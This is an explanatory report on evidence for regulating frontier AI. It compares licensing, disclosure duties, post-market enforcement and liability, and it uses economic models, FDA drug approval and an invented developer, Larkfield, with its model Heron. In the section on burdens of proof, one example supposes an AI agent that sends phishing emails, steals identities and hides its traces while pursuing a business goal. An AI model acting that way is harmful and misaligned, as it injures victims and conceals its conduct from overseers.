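# Evidence needed for licensing AI before release and for liability after harm

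## What are licensing, disclosure duties and liability, and what does each have to prove?

Governments can control the risks of artificial intelligence before a model is released, after it has done harm, or both. They can forbid release until a public authority permits it (licensing). They can leave the decision to the developer but require it to publish or report what it knows (disclosure duties). They can empower an authority to investigate, impose fines and withdraw systems already in use (post-market enforcement), and they can let injured people sue (liability). Governments have long used these tools for medicines, aircraft and banks, and they are now quickly applying them to AI. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which lawmakers enacted almost 150.

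Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Lawyers call a measure ex ante if it applies before an activity or release, and ex post if it applies afterwards. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, illustrates ex post regulation with a drug company's liability for harm to the public once its drug is on sale. The two categories can overlap. Curl and Rozenshtein class licensing and testing before release as preventive and incident reporting as responsive, but they class lawsuits as both, because damages compensate a victim for past harm and the prospect of paying them gives companies a reason to prevent future harm.

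### The modes

Licensing, or approval regulation, bars a developer from releasing a model, or in some versions from training it, until a public authority has judged the test results and approved. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) describes a system in which a product is unlawful until the company that wants to sell it proves otherwise. Under the paper's proposal, developers of high-risk AI would have to demonstrate security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability before sale. A duty to run tests before sale is weaker than licensing. The draft EU AI Act of the time, as the paper describes it, required a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, whereas under the paper's proposal a public authority would authorise the sale after evaluating the developer's written justification.

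Licences can apply at different stages of AI development. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, separates the computing hardware, the training run and the deployment. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. The argument for licensing the earlier stages is that thieves could steal a model, or insiders could leak it, while it is still in the laboratory. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, make the same argument and add that companies often use a model internally or test it on a small scale well before its official release. But they would require licences only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests that large-scale harm is possible and other approaches seem inadequate.

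A disclosure duty legally requires developers to publish or report safety plans, test results or incidents. It keeps regulators informed, but developers can still release without permission. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 paper in favour of such duties, argues that documentation and reporting burden companies far less than rules about what they may build, particularly when companies already plan to do the same work internally.

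Post-market enforcement covers investigations, fines, recalls and withdrawal orders once a system is in use. Anderljung and colleagues write that a supervisory authority can usually demand documents, inspect premises, order audits, publish the names of offenders and, in bad cases, bar a company from the market. Most of this depends on information, so they suggest that companies should also be required to report accidents above a certain severity.

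The forms of liability differ in what the injured person must show. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) lists its elements as duty, breach, causation and damages, meaning that the defendant owed the victim care, fell short of it, and by doing so caused a real loss. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Product liability holds a manufacturer responsible for harm caused by a defect in its product.

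### One release, four regimes

An invented case shows how the modes differ. A company called Larkfield has trained a frontier model, Heron, that writes software and carries out long computer tasks on its own. In Larkfield's tests, Heron found security holes far more often than the company's previous model did. Nobody knows whether that skill would let an unskilled criminal break into, say, a hospital's network. Larkfield wants to release Heron in March. In December, intruders shut down the records system of a regional hospital, and investigators find signs that the intruders used an AI model.

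Under licensing, the regulator decides in the weeks before March whether Heron can be released. Larkfield submits its test results and a description of its safeguards, which officials check, and they may also run their own tests. They know how Heron behaved in the laboratory, but nothing has happened to the hospital yet, so they can't use that as evidence. If the results leave the question of the unskilled criminal open, Heron stays in the laboratory, where neither the intruders nor people who would have put it to good use can use it. There will then be no record of use to show whether the refusal was right.

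Under a disclosure duty, Larkfield releases Heron in March and publishes its safety plan and test results. An official who finds them alarming cannot stop the release for that reason, but can pursue Larkfield for a failure to disclose, such as a missing report or a test result that Larkfield knew about and left out. The evidence for such a failure is in Larkfield's own files, and nobody has to predict anything about hospitals. If nobody can show an omission, Larkfield has complied, whether or not Heron is dangerous.

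Post-market enforcement usually begins with a complaint, an accident report or a news story, in this case probably about the December attack. The authority opens an investigation, demands Heron's usage logs and looks for a broken rule or a danger serious enough to justify withdrawal. By then it has real events to examine, but customers have also had several months to come to rely on the model. If the investigation is inconclusive, Heron stays in use.

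In a lawsuit, the hospital brings the claim and a court decides it, perhaps years later. To prove negligence, the hospital must show that Larkfield should have foreseen this kind of attack, that a reasonably careful company would have taken a precaution that Larkfield did not, and that this failure led to the loss. Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove that Larkfield was careless, but it would still have to connect the attack to Heron. If it cannot prove that connection, its claim fails, it bears its own loss, and Heron remains on sale.

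### Burden, standard and default

These outcomes differ in the burden of proof, which determines who must establish a fact, and the standard of proof, which determines how convincingly they must do so. Together, these set a default, the outcome that stands if nobody proves anything.

Medicines are the clearest example of a default against release. Under the US statute, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect, and the applicant must submit full reports of its safety investigations (govinfo). The burden lies on the drug's sponsor, as a federal appeals court wrote in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration* (OpenJurist). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse a drug without finding it harmful, because federal regulations list "insufficient information" to determine whether the drug is safe as a ground for refusal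 (eCFR). The FDA must also refuse or withdraw approval where "substantial evidence" of effectiveness is lacking, according to a Supreme Court opinion (FindLaw).

For most products in the European Union, by contrast, consumers and their associations must show that a product already on the market is dangerous, according to EUR-Lex's summary *The precautionary principle*. The exceptions are medicines, pesticides and food additives. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains these exceptions as a deliberate reversal of the burden of proof. Where lawmakers require prior approval, they treat a substance as hazardous until business has done the scientific work to show otherwise. They may not authorise its use, except for tests, while the health risk remains too uncertain to evaluate.

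In civil courts, a claim must ordinarily be shown to be more likely true than not. Abungu points out in an informal forum comment on AI liability that this requires far less than perfect proof, because a judge who is more convinced than not will find the defendant liable.

An example with invented numbers shows how the burden and standard of proof work together. Suppose the evidence leaves a 30 percent chance that Heron would let unskilled criminals break into hospitals. If Larkfield must prove safety with 95 percent confidence, it fails, because the evidence supports only 70 percent. If an authority must prove that danger is more likely than not, it fails too, because 30 percent is below half. The same evidence therefore keeps Heron off the market under the first rule and allows it under the second. With these standards, the two rules lead to different outcomes whenever the chance of danger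 is between 5 and 50 percent. Regulators seldom state their standards as percentages, but the effect does not depend on the exact figures. When less is known about a model, the outcome more often depends on who has the burden of proof.

Each default makes different people bear the consequences of ignorance. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that developers at first bear the cost of complying with preventive rules and typically pass it on to consumers, while the harm from waiting falls first on victims, who must then seek compensation through a slow and uncertain process. That process works badly for people who cannot afford lawyers and for large groups whose individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. An authority that acts late also cannot always return people to their earlier position. After Italy's data protection authority banned the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT in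 early 2023, many users were distressed at losing systems they had come to depend on. Malgieri and Pasquale think the bans were warranted, and use them to show that an authority acting after release may do harm whether it bans a system or leaves it available.

The usual argument for putting the burden on AI developers is that they hold the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes it from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* proceedings, where he defended reversing the burden for threats of irreversible damage because the party creating the threat may hold most of the relevant knowledge. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds the same reasoning behind several otherwise different proposals, from compulsory safety arguments to markets in which developers would have to buy compliance services. This is a good argument about who should do the research, but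 it does less to settle what should happen when the developer has done it honestly and the answer is still unclear, which may be the usual result for a new kind of model. The European Commission declined to make the reversed burden a general rule and wanted authorities to consider it case by case. Steven Shavell's economic analysis is the usual starting point for working out when one default serves society better than the other.

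Lawmakers can also change what victims have to prove in a liability claim. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals identities and hides the traces. Under current Rhode Island law, he writes, the victims would have to prove that the developer omitted a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury, and there may be no such precaution. Under Senate Bill 358, a proposal he helped design, the developer would have to pay if the victims proved that the conduct would be a civil wrong if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any intermediary who modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

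The table sets out the usual position in each mode.

| Mode | Who carries the burden | Question to answer | If nobody can prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Developer | Is the model safe enough to release? | Model stays off the market |
| Disclosure duty | Authority | Did the developer fail to report what the law required? | No penalty; model stays in use |
| Post-market enforcement | Authority | Does the system break a rule or pose a danger that justifies action? | Model stays in use |
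| Negligence | Injured person | Did a lack of reasonable care against a foreseeable risk cause the harm? | Victim bears the loss |
| Strict liability | Injured person | Did the defendant's activity or system cause the harm? | Victim bears the loss |
| Product liability | Injured person | Did a defect in the product cause the harm? | Victim bears the loss |

### Kinds of evidence

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Larkfield might give Heron a hundred programs with known security holes and count how many it finds. The result describes the model as it is now, but regulators would mostly use it to predict what people could do with the model. An uplift trial gives more direct evidence for that prediction. It compares how well people do a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with and without a model's help. Larkfield could recruit novices, give half of them Heron and ask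 all of them to break into a practice network. The difference between the groups' results estimates how much Heron adds to what novices could do without it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also concerns the future, and it can use evaluations and trials as evidence. Larkfield might argue that Heron cannot carry out a full attack, that filters would block most attempts to make it try, and that monitoring would catch the rest, with evidence for each step. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports safety cases as a way to move developers from finding failures afterwards to proving safety beforehand. The paper also acknowledges that general-purpose models make this difficult, because their many capabilities may interact or behave differently from one setting to the next.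 It is hard for a developer to argue that a model is safe for a stated use when customers choose the uses.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm. Evidence about an incident shows what happened, to whom and, if the records are good enough, why. A near miss is an event in which a system could have caused serious harm but did not. It would have been a near miss if, in August, a hospital technician had noticed intruders using Heron and disconnected the network in time. A near miss is also a past event, but its value for regulation depends on a judgement about how it might have ended. A trend series is the same measurement repeated over successive models and used to project what comes next. If Larkfield's last four models found 5, 11, 24 and 50 of the hundred security holes, those results are a historical record, but anything inferred from them about the fifth model is a forecast.

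### Forecasts for licensing, incidents for liability?

On a simple view, licensing relies on forecasts, because the regulator must decide before any harm has happened, and liability relies on incidents, because a claim requires an injury. Weil bases part of his case for liability on this contrast. He argues that approval systems depend on regulators' ability to tell acceptable from unacceptable risks while experts still disagree about them, whereas liability can wait for actual injuries and impose a burden that grows with the harm they reveal. Smith reports that some others support licensing because they fear the harms of advanced AI could be too severe for a system that responds only afterwards.

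Negligence fits the simple view badly because it depends on what was foreseeable. The hospital was harmed in December, but Larkfield's duty of care depends on what it knew or should have known in March. The hospital's lawyers would therefore want Larkfield's capability evaluations, any uplift trial and the trend across earlier models, which are much the same documents a licensing authority would have read. Disclosure duties may give the lawyers access to them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* addresses the worry that its proposed rules could produce information that later leads to liability for developers, and replies that this would still depend on people acting on the evidence.

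Licensing regulators can also use evidence from past events. Under the US drug statute, in the text on the Social Security Administration's page for *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the FDA can withdraw an approval if new clinical experience, taken together with the original evidence, means that the drug is no longer shown to be safe. The FDA still does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous. Similarly, Anderljung and colleagues would have AI developers repeat their risk assessments when significant new information about a model emerges after release, and Smith would make monitoring and reporting conditions of the licence. If Heron had such a licence, the regulator would have the December attack as evidence about Heron and about whatever model Larkfield wanted to release next.

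## What does economic theory say about rules beforehand and liability afterwards?

Economists usually compare rules and liability by how much care they lead companies to take before an accident. They judge the result by total cost, which is what companies spend on precautions plus the harm that still occurs. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, where expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A company that knew its own risks and had to pay for all the harm it caused would take such precautions out of self-interest, so liability alone would be enough. Much of the theory is therefore about why liability falls short of this and whether a regulator would do better.

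### The four determinants

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that whether regulation or liability works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone is likely to sue, and how much each approach costs to administer.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to whoever runs the activity, so it works well when that person knows the risk better than an authority could. The companion paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of someone who cuts down a tree in the backyard and hits a neighbour's garage. No authority would know how likely that tree was to hit that garage. But an authority can easily find out how to pasteurise milk, and for some environmental and medical risks it may have expert knowledge that companies lack.

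If a court orders a company with $2 billion to pay $10 billion, the company will pay $2 billion at most, so it has little reason to plan for harm above that amount. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell notes that even a large firm may be able to do far more harm than it could pay for, for example in a nuclear accident.

The chance of a lawsuit matters in much the same way. Victims may not know who hurt them, as when a lung cancer could have come from a workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. Some harms appear only after many years, and others are spread over so many people that no one has enough reason to sue. But administrative cost favours liability, because courts act only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to check everyone, including companies that would never have hurt anybody.

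Shavell thinks existing law broadly follows this pattern, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health or the environment. The companion paper describes the match as very approximate and notes that interest groups also influence what legislators choose.

### What a precaution is worth to the company

Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional developer of the Heron model, could spend $50 million on stronger safeguards. These would lower the chance of Heron causing $10 billion of harm from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, which reduces expected harm from $200 million to $50 million. Society would therefore gain $150 million at a cost of $50 million. The table shows what Larkfield itself would gain under strict liability.

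| Most that Larkfield could pay | Chance that victims sue | Fall in Larkfield's expected payments | Does it buy the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion or more | 100% | $150 million | Yes |
| $10 billion or more | 50% | $75 million | Yes |
| $2 billion | 100% | $30 million | No |
| $2 billion | 50% | $15 million | No |

Larkfield buys the safeguards only if the amount it could pay, multiplied by the chance of a suit, is more than about $3.3 billion. Once the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay, any further increase in harm doesn't affect its decision. If Heron could cause $100 billion of harm, the safeguards would be worth $1.5 billion to society, but a company with $2 billion would still save only $30 million in expected damages by buying them.

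A regulator could require the safeguards, and Larkfield would then have to buy them however little it could pay in damages. But a badly informed regulator may also require them where they do little good. For a second developer whose model could cause at most $1 billion of harm, with the same probabilities, the safeguards would cost $50 million and prevent only $15 million of expected harm, a net loss of $35 million. Under liability, this developer would rightly decline to buy them, even if it were certain to be sued and able to pay in full.

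If the regulator cannot tell the two kinds of developer apart, it has to apply one rule to both. Requiring the safeguards saves $100 million for each developer like Larkfield and adds $35 million in costs for each developer like the second, so it reduces total cost only if more than about 26 percent of developers are like Larkfield. The regulator can also require too little. If it believed that Heron could cause only $3 billion of harm, it would value the safeguards at $45 million and not require them.

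### Using both together

Shavell models these two errors in general terms. Each party decides how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. The parties differ in how much harm an accident would cause. Each knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the distribution, so it sets one standard for all of them. The best standard it can set is the level of care that would suit a party of average risk. Parties with lower risks then have to spend too much, and parties with higher risks may spend too little.

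Under liability, a party considers only the harm it expects to pay for, so it spends too little on care unless a lawsuit is certain and its assets cover the harm. But more dangerous parties still take more care than less dangerous ones, up to the point where the harm equals their assets, and a uniform standard cannot vary care in this way. Regulation does better than liability when assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, or when the parties are similar enough for one standard to fit them all.

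When the law uses both regulation and liability, every party must meet the standard and pay for harm if victims sue. The most dangerous parties then do more than the standard requires because they fear lawsuits. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability, which spares the safest parties some unnecessary expense. This combination is generally the best choice in the model, except when liability alone works perfectly or is so weak that no party would do more than the standard requires.

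In Shavell's numerical example, the best regulatory standard depends on the parties' assets and their chance of being sued. The harm from an accident is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $10,000 to $100,000. A regulator working alone would require each party to spend $86.12 on care. If the parties have $80,000 each and face a 90 percent chance of a suit, the best standard falls to $70, and it affects only parties that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. With assets of $70,000 and a 65 percent chance of a suit, the best standard is $76. With assets of $60,000 and a 50 percent chance, it is $86.12 again, and liability adds nothing to regulation.

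He also considers a regulator that knows something about the danger that the parties do not. If the parties underestimate the risk, liability works even worse, because they have no reason to prepare for harm they do not expect. In a second example, the parties have $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of facing a suit, and they expect a hidden part of the harm to be $10,000. If the regulator knows this part is $20,000, the best standard used alongside liability rises from $70 to $81. If the regulator knows it is zero, no standard is needed, because the parties are already taking more care than the risk justifies. The case for regulating AI therefore depends partly on whether the government knows about dangers that developers have missed or cannot easily judge.

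*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason to use both. Money can only partly compensate for death or serious injury, so negligence liability alone can be inefficient where potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk.

### When nobody knows what a court will require

Even when companies can pay damages and victims sue, negligence liability can fail because a company may not know in advance how much care a court will require. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, show that this uncertainty alone makes negligence liability inefficient, and that regulation beforehand can correct the problem.

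Their 1987 working paper explains that extra care benefits a company in two ways. It makes accidents less likely or less severe (the "injury effect"), and it makes a court less likely to find the company careless after an accident (the "liability effect"). The injury effect is too weak to produce the right amount of care, because the company expects that it will sometimes cause harm without having to pay. The liability effect pushes the other way, toward more care, and can be large because a little more care might save the company from paying anything.

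Suppose that Larkfield would cause an expected $150 million of harm and that a court would be equally likely to find it careless or careful. A $10 million audit would reduce the expected harm by only $5 million, so society is better off without it. But if the audit also cut the chance of Larkfield being found careless from 50 to 30 percent, Larkfield's expected payments would fall from $75 million to $43.5 million, and it would buy the audit. Suppose instead that a $10 million monitoring system would reduce the expected harm by $15 million but cut the chance of Larkfield being found careless only from 50 to 49 percent. Larkfield's expected payments would fall by less than $9 million, so it would decline the system even though the reduction in harm exceeds the cost.

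The working paper gives car accidents as a case where companies and courts know the standard of care well, and genetic engineering as one where they do not. Frontier AI is closer to genetic engineering, because courts have little precedent on what a careful developer does. When the standards a court might apply vary this widely, one more precaution usually has little effect on a developer's chance of losing, so developers are more likely to take too little care than too much. The paper concludes that a regulator's safety standard can help, and that it should be lower than it would be without liability. Shavell reaches the same conclusion from different assumptions, which makes it more credible.

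The original proof multiplied the chance of being found liable by the average harm, but the cases in which a court finds a company careless may also be the ones with above-average harm. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, point out this gap and repair the argument. The repaired argument holds if courts award damages equal to the harm expected beforehand, and if whatever changes the court's view of proper care does not also change the probability of an accident. The first condition may not hold for a new technology, because courts would find it very hard to work out what harm was expected before release.

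### Testing before and after launch

These models are about how much care a company takes against a given risk. When a product is new, nobody may know yet whether it is worth having. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models how companies and regulators find out. In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and q is the probability that it is good, given everything learned so far. q rises with favourable results and falls with unfavourable ones.

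The model starts with an ideal planner who cares about everyone. Before launch, the planner pays for testing and watches q. The planner abandons the product if q falls to a lower cutoff, s, and launches it if q rises to an upper cutoff, S. After launch, the planner learns from people's use of the product without paying for more tests, but a bad product does harm in the meantime. If q then falls to a third cutoff, z, the planner withdraws the product.

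Suppose, using invented numbers, that q starts at 60 percent and the cutoffs are 25 percent for s, 90 percent for S and 40 percent for z. The planner tests until q reaches either 25 or 90 percent. If q reaches 90 percent, the product goes on sale and stays on sale unless later experience lowers q to 40 percent. The withdrawal cutoff, z, is higher than s, the cutoff for abandoning tests, because a product with a 40 percent chance of being good is not worth selling but may still be worth testing.

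A company left to itself would launch at once and never withdraw, because in the model it earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad. Liability changes this by charging the company for the time a bad product is on the market. If the company receives all the benefits of a good product, charging it for the full harm makes it act exactly as the planner would. But some benefits usually go to others, as when a vaccine protects people who have not taken it. Full liability then makes the company bear all of the losses while receiving only part of the gains, so it abandons promising products too early. The best charge is therefore lower than the full harm. Even with that charge, the company gives up too easily on products that look doubtful and launches promising ones on too little evidence, because information is worth less to the company than to society.

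An authority could instead order withdrawal when q falls to z. The company would then be more persistent in testing than under a liability charge that led it to withdraw at the same point, because it keeps whatever it earns before withdrawal and so has more to gain from reaching the market. It may launch sooner or later than it would under liability. Higher profits make delay more expensive, but if the company waits for better test results, it starts further above the withdrawal cutoff and can expect to sell the product for longer.

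Under authorization, an agency controls both launch and withdrawal, and the company decides only when to stop testing. If the company receives nearly all the benefits of a good product, it tests for too long. Approval is worth more to it than to society because it would share the gains from a good product but bear none of the harm from a bad one. A liability charge can correct this, and the agency can then use the planner's cutoffs for launch and withdrawal. If most of the benefits go to others, the company stops testing too soon, and liability would make this worse. The best policy in the model therefore removes liability, in effect letting approval bar lawsuits, and the agency makes both cutoffs more lenient than the planner's.

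Henry and colleagues compare these predictions with three kinds of product.

| Product | Benefits to others | Approval before sale | Monitoring and withdrawal | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most consumer products | None | Little | Little | Important |
| Aircraft | Intermediate | Lenient certification | Some | Important |
| Drugs | Large | Clinical trials | Some | Rare |

Aircraft fit the model fairly well. The US aviation regulator lets manufacturers certify much of their own work, and according to an official audit quoted in the paper, one manufacturer approved 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX took 394 days from its first flight. Drugs fit less well, because the model predicts lenient approval for products with large benefits to others, yet drugs take an average of twelve years to get from preclinical testing to approval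 in the United States. Henry and colleagues reply that monitoring after approval is weak, and that research subsidies reduce the need for leniency. They may be right, but if a regime counts as lenient whenever any part of it is lenient, the comparison illustrates the model more than it tests it.

### Who looks for the harm?

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) includes a tradeoff that the earlier models leave out. A company that uses staff and computing power to look for harm has less left for finishing its product. The paper's example is OpenAI, which promised 20 percent of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, never provided that share, and later disbanded the team.

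In their model, a company divides its resources between developing a product and researching its possible harm. Spending more on research makes the company more likely to find out how harmful the product is, but makes the product less likely to succeed. Everyone learns what the research finds. The regulator cannot investigate until the product is on sale. If the harm is known by then, the regulator can ban the product, or allow it and impose a fine. If the harm is unknown, the regulator can investigate at its own expense or try to ban the product as a precaution. It cannot impose a fine, because fines require proof of harm.

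Ideally, whichever side can do the research at lower cost would do most of it. The paper's examples are aerospace, where regulators already know how to assess harm, and digital platforms, where companies are better placed to do so. But companies may have no reason to do their part. Suppose Heron would earn Larkfield $1 billion, and proof of moderate harm would bring a $300 million fine. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, Larkfield keeps the full $1 billion when nobody finds harm and $700 million when somebody does, so its own research could only cost it money.

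If the regulator would instead ban a product whose harm is unknown, Larkfield earns nothing without proof and $700 million with it, so the research pays. But the regulator in the model cares about consumers and ignores company profits. When the expected harm is large, this regulator investigates too little unless the fine takes the company's entire profit. A fine of $1 billion would leave Larkfield with nothing whether or not it researched the harm. In general, whenever the rules lead the regulator to act efficiently, the company does no research into harm.

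Lawmakers can restore the company's incentive only by making the regulator less efficient. They would allow bans without proof but limit fines and the regulator's budget for investigations, so that the company risks more by staying silent than by disclosing. This works only if the expected harm is greater than the benefit to consumers, and even then the losses may outweigh the gains. In one set of examples, a product brings consumers a benefit of 1 and society a total benefit of 2. With an expected harm of 1.49, an ideal planner would have the company spend 40 percent of its resources on harm research, but the best achievable rules lead it to spend nothing. With an expected harm of 1.65, the planner would have it spend 43 percent, and the best achievable rules lead it to spend 38 percent.

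Licensing gives companies a stronger incentive to look for harm. If a developer cannot sell a product until it has shown how harmful the product is, all its profit depends on that research, and in the economic model companies do more of it than would be ideal. The choice between licensing and liability therefore affects how much evidence exists, as well as how officials use it. If developers published little about a danger when they could sell their AI models anyway, that does not show that they could not have produced the evidence.

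Competition tends to reduce each company's research into harm. In another of the paper's examples, a company without rivals spends 47.5 percent of its resources on looking for harm. When two companies compete for the whole market and the better-developed product usually wins, neither spends anything on it. When luck matters much more to which product wins, each spends about 31 percent, and the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm is 52 percent, slightly higher than for the single company. How much safety research competing AI developers would do voluntarily therefore depends partly on whether a small delay is likely to lose them the market.

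### How well the assumptions fit frontier AI

Shavell's concerns about payment and lawsuits apply well to AI. A model with millions of users could cause more harm than its developer could pay for, and victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. His assumption that each company knows its own risk is less convincing, since even Larkfield does not know whether unskilled criminals could use Heron against a hospital. One of his main objections to regulation, that it sets a uniform standard, is also weaker for AI, because few companies train frontier models and a regulator could examine each of them separately.

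The models of testing assume a single product that stays the same. Figueroa and colleagues have in mind products such as asbestos and lead-based paint, which are hard to modify once the harm is discovered. Developers can retrain an AI model, add filters or restrict who may use it, and customers can modify it too. Evidence about the March version of Heron may therefore be a poor guide to the version in use in December. This flexibility also gives regulators options between allowing an AI model and banning it. Figueroa and colleagues represent these options only roughly, by treating a fine as money that the company could have to spend on reducing the harm.

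Henry and colleagues assume that a product is simply good or bad. A frontier model can be useful to most customers but dangerous when used by a few, which q cannot represent. Figueroa and colleagues allow the harm to be of any size, but in their model research reveals it either exactly or not at all, whereas most tests of AI models give partial and disputed answers. They acknowledge that if evidence came gradually, the law would need a standard of proof for deciding when it justified a fine. They also warn that their result may not hold for technologies with "emergent capabilities", where a breakthrough appears rather suddenly as developers scale up. The same assumptions could then lead to several different outcomes.

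In both models, test results are also public. That is reasonable for drugs, because companies must reveal the results of clinical trials, but an AI developer may be able to keep unfavourable results to itself unless it has a duty to disclose them. In the main model of Henry and colleagues, bad news builds up gradually, so the company or the regulator can withdraw the product in time. They also consider a version in which a single event does the damage, which is closer to what people fear from a catastrophic misuse of AI. Once that event has happened, it is too late for liability to persuade the company to withdraw the product.

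Finally, the models of testing rely on withdrawal, which in the version by Henry and colleagues costs nothing and ends the harm. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) study the case where undoing a decision is expensive. In their basic model, if the company would go ahead once allowed, a regulator should block an activity beforehand only if the activity is expected to do more harm than good and would be costly enough to undo.

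Suppose Heron is equally likely to bring society $8 billion of benefits a year or $10 billion of harm a year, that one year of use would reveal which, and that the model would then stay in use for five more years unless withdrawn. Society's expected loss in the first year is $1 billion. If withdrawal costs nothing, releasing Heron is still worthwhile, because the even chance of $40 billion in later benefits is worth $20 billion and the regulator can avoid the later harm by withdrawing the model. If withdrawal costs more than $38 billion, the regulator should refuse the release.

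Withdrawing a model that runs only on its developer's computers may cost little at first, but the cost rises as businesses and hospitals come to depend on the model. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, no authority can recover all the copies. Companies can also deliberately make withdrawal more expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook's integration of WhatsApp into its platform made a later break-up costlier. A regulator that plans to allow a release and correct mistakes later therefore needs evidence beforehand of what a withdrawal would cost and whether it would work.

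## What must a regulator know before it can approve or refuse a product?

A regulator judging a product before it has harmed anyone needs tests that would reveal a danger if there were one, and a rule for when the remaining doubt is small enough to approve the product. Drug regulators have been developing both for most of a century, and people who want AI models licensed often propose an "FDA for AI".

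### How drug approval works

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, each of which strengthens the other. Officials can dictate how a company runs its trials because they need the results for their decision, and companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator usually demands more proof than they would. Companies also need future approvals, since most of the profit in medicines comes from new products, so a company that misleads the FDA about one drug risks the approval of its next one.

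A company first tests a new molecule on animals. It then tests for basic toxicity in healthy people in Phase I trials, and for safety and effectiveness in patients in Phase II and III trials. The regulator sees the results at roughly the same time as the company. The company then submits a new drug application, a dossier containing the trial results and other data, such as manufacturing details. The regulator bases its decision on this dossier.

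The company must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains that the law defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. These investigations usually compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, because some people recover anyway and others feel better after taking a placebo. The drug's benefits must also outweigh its risks, so FDA may refuse a drug that works. A more dangerous drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.

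For a long time the FDA normally asked for two pivotal trials, the main trials it relies on for approval. Congress has allowed it to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997, and in February 2026 the agency's leaders made that the default, according to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*. The medical news outlet AJMC expects the change to matter most for common diseases, because drugs for cancer and rare diseases were often already approved on a single trial.

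The FDA draft also explains when one trial may not be enough. The chance that a drug is useless despite passing a trial depends on how likely it was to work beforehand, how often the trial detects drugs that work, and how often it passes drugs that don't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and a trial passes 90 percent of those and 2.5 percent (the common limit) of the useless ones. Then 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so a fifth of the successes are false. If 500 of the 1,000 work, fewer than 3 percent of the successes are false. The same result is therefore weaker evidence when scientists understand little about the disease or how the drug acts on it.

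Trials of this size are better at establishing benefits than at ruling out harms. For drugs taken long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening, FDA guidance on risk assessment generally recommends testing on 1,500 people, of whom 300 to 600 take the drug for six months and 100 for a year. According to the guidance, no group tested before approval could be large enough to reveal every problem. The FDA therefore collects reports of side effects after approval, often requires further trials, and can change the label or withdraw the drug. But Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. A regulator that approves a product on condition that the developer investigates it later can't assume that the investigation will happen.

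### Does frontier AI meet the same conditions?

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval depends on conditions outside the approval process. Regulators can identify the product and the company, measure the risk, see whether companies have done the tests, and catch those who sell without approval. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that frontier AI does not yet meet these conditions but think it could in future.

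A drug molecule is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients. But an AI model can become more dangerous after testing, for example when customers build software around it that lets it use tools and carry out longer tasks. Developers and customers could hardly improve anything if every such change required a new approval, but if none did, an approval might cover a system the regulator never saw.

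A regulator must also decide which models need approval. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal based mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft, would cover any model that developers plan to train with more than a set amount of computation. One of the main challenges it lists is that this threshold may be inadequate, since computation is only a rough guide to danger. Regulation would begin before training, partly to protect models from theft. The regulator would authorise the training run, monitor it, and settle with the developer which requirements the finished model must meet and which experiments would show this.

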